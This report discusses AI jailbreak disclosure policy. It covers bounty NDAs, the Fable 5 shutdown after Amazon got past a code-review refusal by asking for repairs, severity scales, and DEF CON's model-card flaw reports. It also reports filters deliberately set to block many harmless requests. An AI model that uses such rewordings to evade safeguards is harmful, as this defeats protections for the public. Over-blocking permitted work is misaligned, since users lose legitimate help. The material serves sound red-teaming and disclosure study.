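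A participant in Anthropic's program may reveal that the program exists and that she belongs to it, but not whether she broke the safeguards. This is odd for a company that will soon give other people's software projects 30 days to fix a serious bug before disclosing it. The EU's Code of Practice limits how long signatories can make some independent evaluators wait before publishing, but it is unclear whether a bounty participant would count as one.

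The critics also object that the companies grade reports themselves, using rubrics that participants can't see. A developer that publicizes how well its model withstood outside testing has a motive to call a jailbreak less than universal. In Anthropic's demo, for example, four participants got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic decided that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. Anthropic published its reasons and the winners' names that time. Under the current NDA, a participant who thought Anthropic had graded her unfairly couldn't show the jailbreak to an outside expert without Anthropic's permission.

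Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone whom the company rejects, or who won't sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak, and that they themselves have had to approach people they knew at the companies. "Nowhere" is slightly too strong, because since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of biology jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public forums. But that offer doesn't clearly cover someone who has discovered a jailbreak and rightly kept it private. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks is open to anyone and doesn't require an NDA, so the company evidently can run an open channel.

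Testers who stay out of the bounties may use their findings in more harmful ways. Many already publish jailbreaks on X, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market. Commenters on the forum Hacker News criticized the GPT-5.5 round for its NDA, and one who was interested in the work thought signing was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many good testers stay away, but the companies could find out by asking people who start an application and don't finish it.

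The NDAs may also stop participants from warning other developers. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's program discovers that her jailbreak also works on GPT-5.6. Read literally, the program's terms require her to get Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI, even though OpenAI's customers are at risk. If she has joined both programs, she may need permission from each company to talk to the other. Anthropic would probably agree in an obvious emergency, but she shouldn't have to rely on that. The developers could share the finding themselves under an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among its members. The critics want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

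### How much secrecy the danger justifies

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people without scientific training, who can't recognize a wrong answer and need help with almost every stage of making a weapon. A universal jailbreak gives them detailed help throughout the process, while one that works on a single question gives them little.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a process with N sequential steps. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps. With a perfect universal jailbreak it would be 100% for any number of steps. This shows why the last few questions on a company's list matter so much. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it leaves out whatever the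 attacker can learn elsewhere, so the researchers treat their version as an illustration and not an estimate.

Anthropic has good reason to restrict disclosure of "even resolved" jailbreaks. A jailbreak it has blocked may still work on another company's model, and someone might get it past the new filter by changing it slightly. Publishing an old curl bug, by contrast, can't hurt a user who has already updated. Anthropic also has to keep its list of test questions private if it wants to reuse them.

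Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer can block it, and they would keep NDAs for harmful answers and full prompts. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers tell governments at any time, and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

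Under an agreement like this, a researcher might write that she had found a universal biology jailbreak in a named model, that it got the model to answer all of the company's questions, and that the company took six weeks to block it. Customers and regulators would learn how long the safeguards had been broken, but criminals would get little help in finding another jailbreak. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "general" description, because an expert may be able to rebuild a method from a rather vague one. The company could check a draft for dangerous detail before publication, but it should have a deadline and no right to remove something merely because it was embarrassing.

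The critics want developers to publish a grading rubric detailed enough for a biologist to judge whether a submission meets it. A complete rubric for one of Anthropic's questions would list the details that make an answer useful to an attacker, so Anthropic can't publish it. But the company can publish the rest; Sharma and colleagues disclosed the number of questions and the half-detail threshold without making the test less safe. An independent expert with access to the full rubric could hear appeals, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. Under their proposal, a company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to count such cases in its published statistics.

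They also ask for programs that stay open all year. Both companies now have such programs for biology, although OpenAI's became permanent only a few weeks before their article appeared.

### The UK proposal for safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post by the UK government's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examines how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure could help with safeguard bypasses, their term for ways around a model's protections, including jailbreaks. It appeared on September 2, 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI's first biology bounty. It builds on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and the institute's experience of judging a public competition in attacking AI agents.

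According to Professional Security, they suggested principles for a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. The names follow the usual distinction between a bug bounty and a VDP. By that distinction, OpenAI and Anthropic have built bounties for biology jailbreaks but no general disclosure program. In ordinary software, someone who can't get into a private bounty can still report flaws through the company's VDP.

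Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the practical advice, which is to define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and, before inviting outsiders, to fix the weaknesses that an internal review can find. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. If every conversation had an ID that OpenAI could look up, its staff could count a researcher's failed attempts as well as the successful ones, which would make the 50% rule much easier to apply fairly.

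The NCSC and the institute expected outside reports to keep safeguards up to date after a model's release and to encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that sorting the reports could cost a lot, and that a developer needs good basic security before starting a program. A program doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left several questions to further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how public a program should be, and how companies should handle an attack that works on more than one of their models.

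## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the rating of severity

In 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute left open how to judge the severity of a jailbreak. In June 2026, a dispute over that question took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, offline for almost three weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. The US government treated the finding as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor.

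### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it filters against dangerous hacking requests. It set the filters to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin" that makes dangerous ones less likely to get through.

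Katie Moussouris described Amazon's tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the security company she runs. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could make the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's code.

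Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reported on June 15 that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested Fable. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice.

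The government received the report on the evening of Thursday, June 11, when Amazon called administration officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Events on Friday, June 12, moved quickly (all times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
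- At 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls on both models.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

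Anthropic sent Moussouris the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She probably had it before the letter arrived, because she writes that nobody expected the export controls. Kahn also relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have helped bring the controls about. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic mentions whether Amazon had agreed to let her read the paper. Disclosure policies usually specify whom finders may show a report to, and they could just as easily specify when a vendor may seek a second opinion.

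Soon after the launch, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got around Fable's restrictions, using a method involving several AI agents. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that this was not a true jailbreak because it had not bypassed the separate filters. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that such disputes tend to produce little reproducible evidence on either side. Pliny's claim may have added to the government's alarm, but the paper Moussouris read and Anthropic's later repair concern only Amazon's method.

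### What each side thought the report showed

The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained their reasons mostly through the press. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos.

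The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. In an account relayed by The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's source told Axios that the government had demanded a shutdown without explaining the threat. Both accounts may be true if they describe different calls on the same day.

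Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities in the report were simple and that weaker models could find them. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned that Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

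Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed any safeguard. She called repairing code and testing the repair "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". But Fable had refused one wording of the request and accepted another, so the researchers had got past a refusal, even if the refusal was unwarranted. The exploit is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's later list of what Fable's filters should block includes developing exploits.

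Anthropic asked whether an attacker could get the same output elsewhere, while the administration seems to have worried more about what else the method might extract from an exceptionally capable model. Amazon's tests can't show what else it might extract, because a model that finds easy bugs may or may not find hard ones under the same request. Trying the method on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find would have been more informative. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no such ability, but its post doesn't describe a test like this.

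### The repair and what outsiders confirmed

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time.

Moussouris had written that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the first part if Anthropic's figure is right, but Anthropic concedes that the filter now flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the fix may achieve very little for bugs as easy as Amazon's. It helps only if the method would also have worked on harder bugs.

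Outsiders have confirmed parts of this story. One of them, Moussouris, co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and says Anthropic isn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she describes reading the paper, not repeating the experiments. Her account is therefore good evidence of what Amazon reported, but weaker evidence of what other models can do.

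About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, arguing that several other models could review code similarly. The signatories know those models from daily work, but Moussouris, who also signed, says the others had not read the paper.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Because the safeguards had changed in the meantime, this approval doesn't show that the government came to agree with Anthropic about Amazon's report.

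The best independent test came later, in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), which reported attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI almost certainly tested Fable with the new filter, so we can infer little from the result about the version that Amazon attacked. Safeguards that hold in one test may also still be breakable. Five days after the report, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

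According to The Executive Brief, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method. The allegation remains unconfirmed, and it was unclear what evidence supported it. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for such use, but it does not mention the allegation in either of its two posts about the episode.

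### Why ordinary severity scores fit badly

Software companies usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and how much doing so would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems.

Amazon's method did not expose private data on Anthropic's systems, alter those systems or knock them offline, so a literal application of CVSS gives it a score of zero. One could instead count the damage to whoever the attacker hacks next. But that could be anyone from a blogger to a power company, so almost any jailbreak that helps with hacking might deserve a 10.

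The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. An attacker who could already hire someone to flood a website with traffic gains little from a model that writes a program to do it. The CVSS base score doesn't include this comparison, because a flaw in one server is equally dangerous whether or not other servers have flaws.

Developers probably can't prevent every jailbreak, so they need a way to decide which ones to deal with first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for ranking jailbreaks by a standard measure of severity.

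### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by July 3, when SecurityBrief UK covered it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

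- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the method works. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
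- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the model revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if the jailbreak would take a long time to block, or if the jailbreak became worse when combined with another.

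Suppose Anthropic receives two reports. Tomas has found a sentence that reliably gets the model to point out a famous old bug in a web server, and has posted the sentence online. Ines has spent four months developing a prompt that makes the model write working exploits for unknown bugs in many kinds of software. A beginner could paste in her prompt and use the result, but she has shown it only to Anthropic.

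| Criterion | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners find the bug | Full score |
| Breadth | None, because it works on one bug | Full score |
| Ease of weaponization | High | Full score |
| Discoverability | Full score, because it is public | None, because she keeps it secret |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 if it leaks, perhaps lower until then |

Tomas's report gets the lowest level even though his method is easy and public, which seems right. The rating for Ines is more awkward. Her report scores lower than it would if she had published her prompt, so it might be handled later. Anthropic can raise the level, but it shouldn't have to use its discretion to avoid penalizing a responsible reporter. It would be better to rate the danger as if the method were public, and use the secrecy only to decide how much time there is for a fix.

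By Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's report would be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in it. An official who believed that the same method would uncover much harder bugs would rate its capability gain as high. The scale would have narrowed the June argument to one testable criterion, though it would not have ended it.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

When Anthropic brought Fable back, it also opened a program on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of the model. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, describes how the program rates reports with the CJS criteria. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the program doesn't pay, although the post calls it a bug bounty.

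In other ways, the terms are better for researchers than those of the biology bounties. The program requires no NDA, so participants may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. This makes the program much closer to an ordinary VDP, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no maximum wait before publication.

The two critics plausibly attribute the difference in terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic had just lost its main product in a dispute over a cyber jailbreak. There is also a better reason: publishing cyber jailbreaks later does less harm than publishing a method for getting help with a biological weapon, if Anthropic is right that many cyber jailbreaks reveal little that other models wouldn't.

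Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Researchers also need to know what the model is supposed to refuse, which now depends on the user's level of access. In October, Anthropic expanded a program that gives verified security professionals access with fewer blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten complex hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The filters for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for approved attack testers blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because the same output can be a serious jailbreak on one account and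 normal service on another, a report should state the finder's level of access.

Anthropic also confirmed that anyone can use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in source code they own. Amazon's researchers did something close to this in June with the code they had written themselves. But a filter can't easily detect whether a user owns the code they paste in.

### Who sets the baseline

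Measuring the capability gain requires a reliable comparison with weaker models. In its June tests, Anthropic chose those models, ran the tests and judged the results itself, while losing business every day of the shutdown. Its conclusion may well be correct, but to check it, an outsider would need to know which models Anthropic compared, how many attempts each one got and how much help the testers gave them.

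Anthropic's draft also leaves unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Suppose one prompt gets three companies' models to write the same dangerous exploit, which none of them would write otherwise. If each company compares its jailbroken model with the other two after they have also been jailbroken, each can report a capability gain of zero, and the prompt would look harmless because it works on all three. The comparison should include only what other models do without a jailbreak, except where a jailbroken version is already in common use.

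0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing score from a bounty platform for AI flaws, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly by how many models and vendors they affect, so a prompt that works on all three companies' models gets a higher score than one that works on only one of them. This suits a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn, while the CJS scale is better for judging what an attacker gains.

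### How ratings age

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the baseline for rating severity changes over time. If a jailbroken model had found this bug in December 2021, and we assume no other tool could have found it then, the capability gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects the bug, so the same output would add no capability and would be rated CJS-0. A rating should therefore include its date and list the tools used for comparison.

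Comparing each model with the latest alternatives can also hide a slow increase in danger. Suppose that each new model, once jailbroken, finds 20% more exploitable bugs than the best tool already available, and that attackers soon have unrestricted access to something just as good. After five such steps, attackers can find about two and a half times as many bugs as at the start (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5), though each jailbreak added only 20% and may have been rated low. The comparison is still useful, because blocking one model doesn't help much if attackers have another just as good. But a government that worries about the total danger should also measure models against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

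### Whether developers should grade themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide alone how fast to respond. The CJS rule against lowering a provisional level offers only limited protection against this, because the developer also chooses the four scores that determine the level. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor but pointed out that Anthropic was now trying to write rules for the whole industry.

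Leaving the severity rating to the finder or the government wouldn't be much better. A finder may exaggerate to get attention, and in June the government acted without showing Anthropic any written evidence. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

The developer can reasonably make the first rating, because it has the logs and often has to act within hours. If it rates a jailbreak high or critical, or if the finder objects to the rating, a body such as CAISI could repeat the comparison with other models and publish the severity level without the jailbreak method. CAISI is part of the department that imposed the export controls, so a tester outside the government might be more convincing in a dispute like this one.

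### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

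| | Anthropic's CJS draft | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical, from four scores of 0 to 3 |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
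| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Status | Early draft, July 2026 | Open for comments until December 21, 2026 |

According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's discovery score now depends on how hard a jailbreak is to find rather than on whether the reporter keeps it secret. That would solve the problem with Ines's report. The capability gain also sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, so a public, easy method can't get a high rating if it adds no capability.

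The Forum advises against relying on its framework until the consultation ends, so it's too early to speak of adoption. It also cautions that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

Both scales are for hacking, and their main criterion makes them unsuitable for many other flaws. The retailer's biased refunds would get the lowest rating no matter how many people lost money. A severity scale for bias would have to measure how many customers are affected, how much each one loses and how often it happens.

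## The DEF CON test of flaw reports on an open language model

Cattell and colleagues proposed judging flaws that the jailbreak scales don't fit, such as the biased refunds, by whether the model behaves as its developer said it would. In August 2024, hackers at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, tried out part of this proposal on a real language model.

### The developer's stated intent as the standard

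The proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, defines a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This is narrower than the broad sense of "flaw", which covers violations of anyone's policy, because the developer sets the intent and scope.

Intent means the model's purpose, its intended uses and how well it should perform. Scope means its limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. The developer publishes both in an extended model card. (An ordinary model card describes what a model is for and how it did in tests.)

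One example is a malware detector that is stated to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones at any customer with more than 100 machines. A single missed virus is consistent with those rates, but missing 30% of the viruses at one large bank is a flaw, even if the average over all customers is within the stated rate.

The card should describe the whole system, including its filters. A language model may be able to produce hate speech that a filter keeps from reaching users. The developer can list hate speech as a weakness of the model and still state that the system blocks it. A finder can then report any hate speech that gets through.

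The CVE program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, but under this proposal the same behavior may be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. If the retailer stated that its refund offers do not depend on the customer's name, Nadia's study would be a valid flaw report, and nobody would have to argue about whether she had defeated a security control.

A report contains the inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and then whether the behavior is outside the stated intent and scope. It can reject a report because the finder chose a skewed sample. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the developer for confidential data. In Nadia's case, the panel could inspect the retailer's real refund records without showing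 them to her. This would let the panel check a vendor's unsupported claim that a system performs within normal limits.

Cattell and colleagues also want software to verify reports by running the submitted examples. After a fix, it would rerun them from time to time, because the flaw may return in a later version of the model. The developer can add the examples to its training data, which is useful but makes the rerun less informative. A model may learn the right answers to 20 reported prompts and still fail on 20 similar ones, so the check should include new prompts of the same kind.

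In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a short note from the group that runs AI events at DEF CON, Sven Cattell acknowledged that the process was untested. He hoped the 2024 event would provide some case studies.

### What the hackers had to show

At the first such event, in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to break some of the most advanced models, including GPT-4, according to Fortune (2024). They mostly looked for single prompts that produced a bad answer. For the second event, Generative Red Team 2, the organizers chose one model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Another model, WildGuard, screened OLMo's conversations for harmful requests and answers.

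*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Its authors include members of the panel that judged the reports, as well as Cattell and his co-author Avijit Ghosh, so it is not an independent evaluation.

The organizers wanted participants to succeed, so they gave OLMo a model card with few details and deliberately unachievable claims, including that it suited all common uses of a language model. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as a vendor receiving complaints. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explained in advance that the staff would pay a bounty if a report led them to change the card. It suggested looking for groups that no published test covered, such as the Māori, and for averages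 that hid worse results for some groups.

AI Village's *Rubric* set three criteria. For "significance", the panel would check whether the report showed a violation that called for changing the card or the model. For "consistency", it would check whether a published test already covered the behavior and, if so, demand stronger proof. For "evidence", participants had to explain how they had chosen and processed their prompts and how many they had tried.

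The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not report only the failures and hide the rest. When the panel checked some reports against the logs, it found several whose data did not support the argument. Screenshots that a stranger emails to a vendor don't come with a complete log for this kind of check.

Most participants were used to reporting software bugs, for which one working demonstration is enough, and they sent in single jailbreaks. After half a day of judging, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card. It soon paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. The panel realized that people could mass-produce jailbreaks and stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

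In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes submitting flaw reports at the event. He had little experience with language models and had to ask what a model card was. The panel returned an early report and asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and compare its failure rate with the one he had found. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and the panel asked for still more prompts. One of his reports led to a new line in the model card, warning that a certain way of altering prompts could reduce refusals of malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. He earned $2,350, including a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues, who tell his story without naming him, believe he would have given up without the $50 payments.

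Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, won the prize for the best single report. He describes the work in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He too began with a jailbreak, but after talking to an organizer he realized he was supposed to attack the model card. He asked OLMo to summarize Nevada's AI Sanitation Bill, which doesn't exist, and it supplied a bill number and a description. The panel thought his first eight prompts were promising but wanted 20. His final report led the institute to update the model card with a warning about professional advice.

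### What the panel learned

Judging 200 reports took a lot of work, since each was in effect a small scientific paper. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage and gave a full review only to those that passed quicker checks. Some decisions needed a lawyer, and others depended on why the user had asked or on what a particular culture considers offensive. According to Shea-Blymyer, the organizers required English on the second day because the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean.

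The panel also discovered a mistake in its own setup. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected, and the participants didn't know the system worked this way. Many of their reports therefore described how the organizers had connected the two models, and might not apply to OLMo and WildGuard in another product. A retailer that rents a model and adds its own filter could easily make a similar mistake.

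CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event's emphasis on process and rigor a step in the right direction. But the event tested only part of the proposal. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* describes a plan for independent experts to mediate disputes. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who helped participants improve their reports, but no case in which an outsider overruled the panel. A company that expects a lawsuit would also probably be harder to convince than the institute, which had no sales to protect and was hoping for good reports.

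### Why one bad answer rarely proves a flaw

According to Shea-Blymyer, the card stated that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer doesn't contradict this, because the card allows for up to five in every hundred. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that a tester needs only 100 attempts, on average, to find a failure in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time.

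The tester has to show too many failures for the stated rate to be true. If the real failure rate is 5%, someone who tries 20 prompts has a 26% chance of seeing at least two failures. So two failures in 20 are weak evidence against the stated rate, even though they are 10% of the sample. Ten failures in 100 are much better evidence, because the chance of seeing at least that many is only about 3%.

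Shea-Blymyer wondered whether the card should change if a tester showed that the model refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. Statistics alone can't answer this. Suppose these questions make up a tenth of the developer's test and the model refuses 95.6% of the others. The average is still 95%, as the developer claimed, even though left-handed people get worse protection. The tester would need a card with a claim about each group, or would have to argue that readers will assume the average applies to every group.

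A small number of attempts also gives a poor estimate of how often an attack works. Suppose a tester hijacks an agent in six of ten attempts. That seems to pass OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold comfortably. But the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with such a result, is very wide:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of attempts (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives an interval of about 31% to 83% for the attack's true success rate. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to 50% to 69%.

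*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples because the simplest textbook formula fails there. If an attack fails in all ten attempts, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which implies that the attack can never work, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%. The choice matters much less with more data. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 264 successes in 300 attempts, the two intervals differ by only about half a percentage point at each end.

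A report of bias usually compares two rates. Suppose a model refuses 12% of requests that mention one group and 4% of otherwise similar requests that mention another, with 200 different prompts for each group. That is 24 refusals against 8, a difference of 8 percentage points. With samples this large, the usual formula for the interval works reasonably well:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

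This gives 8 ± 5.3 points, or roughly 3 to 13. The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true gap may be much smaller or larger than 8 points. The same percentages from fewer prompts would be much weaker evidence.

| Prompts per group | Refusals | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 and 2 | −3 to 19 points |
| 200 | 24 and 8 | 3 to 13 points |
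| 1,000 | 120 and 40 | 6 to 10 points |

These intervals assume that each answer is separate evidence. If a model always answers the same prompt the same way, running 20 prompts ten times each is no better than running them once. The 200 answers per group would then give an interval of about −9 to 25 points. The panel therefore had good reason to ask Farley for more prompts after he had collected 500 answers.

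Testers can also mislead themselves by checking many groups. If a model treats 20 groups alike, someone who runs 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Searching existing test results for groups with worse scores, as AI Village advises, is a good way to form a suspicion, but the tester should then check it with new prompts.

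One bad answer is still enough if the developer has promised that something will never happen, or if the answer contains a real customer's address.

### Tests of the tests

The calculations above assume that the developer measured its own model properly. The organizers at DEF CON made the same assumption, but AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that some of the tests used to write model cards were faulty and could give false assurance. The organizers also found that the format of participants' findings made them hard for developers to use at scale.

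They therefore planned a third event at which participants would earn bounties for finding errors and gaps in the tests themselves. AI Village announced it for DEF CON in August 2025. The group's overview of its events includes the announcement but no results, so the 2024 trial is still the best-documented test of the proposal.

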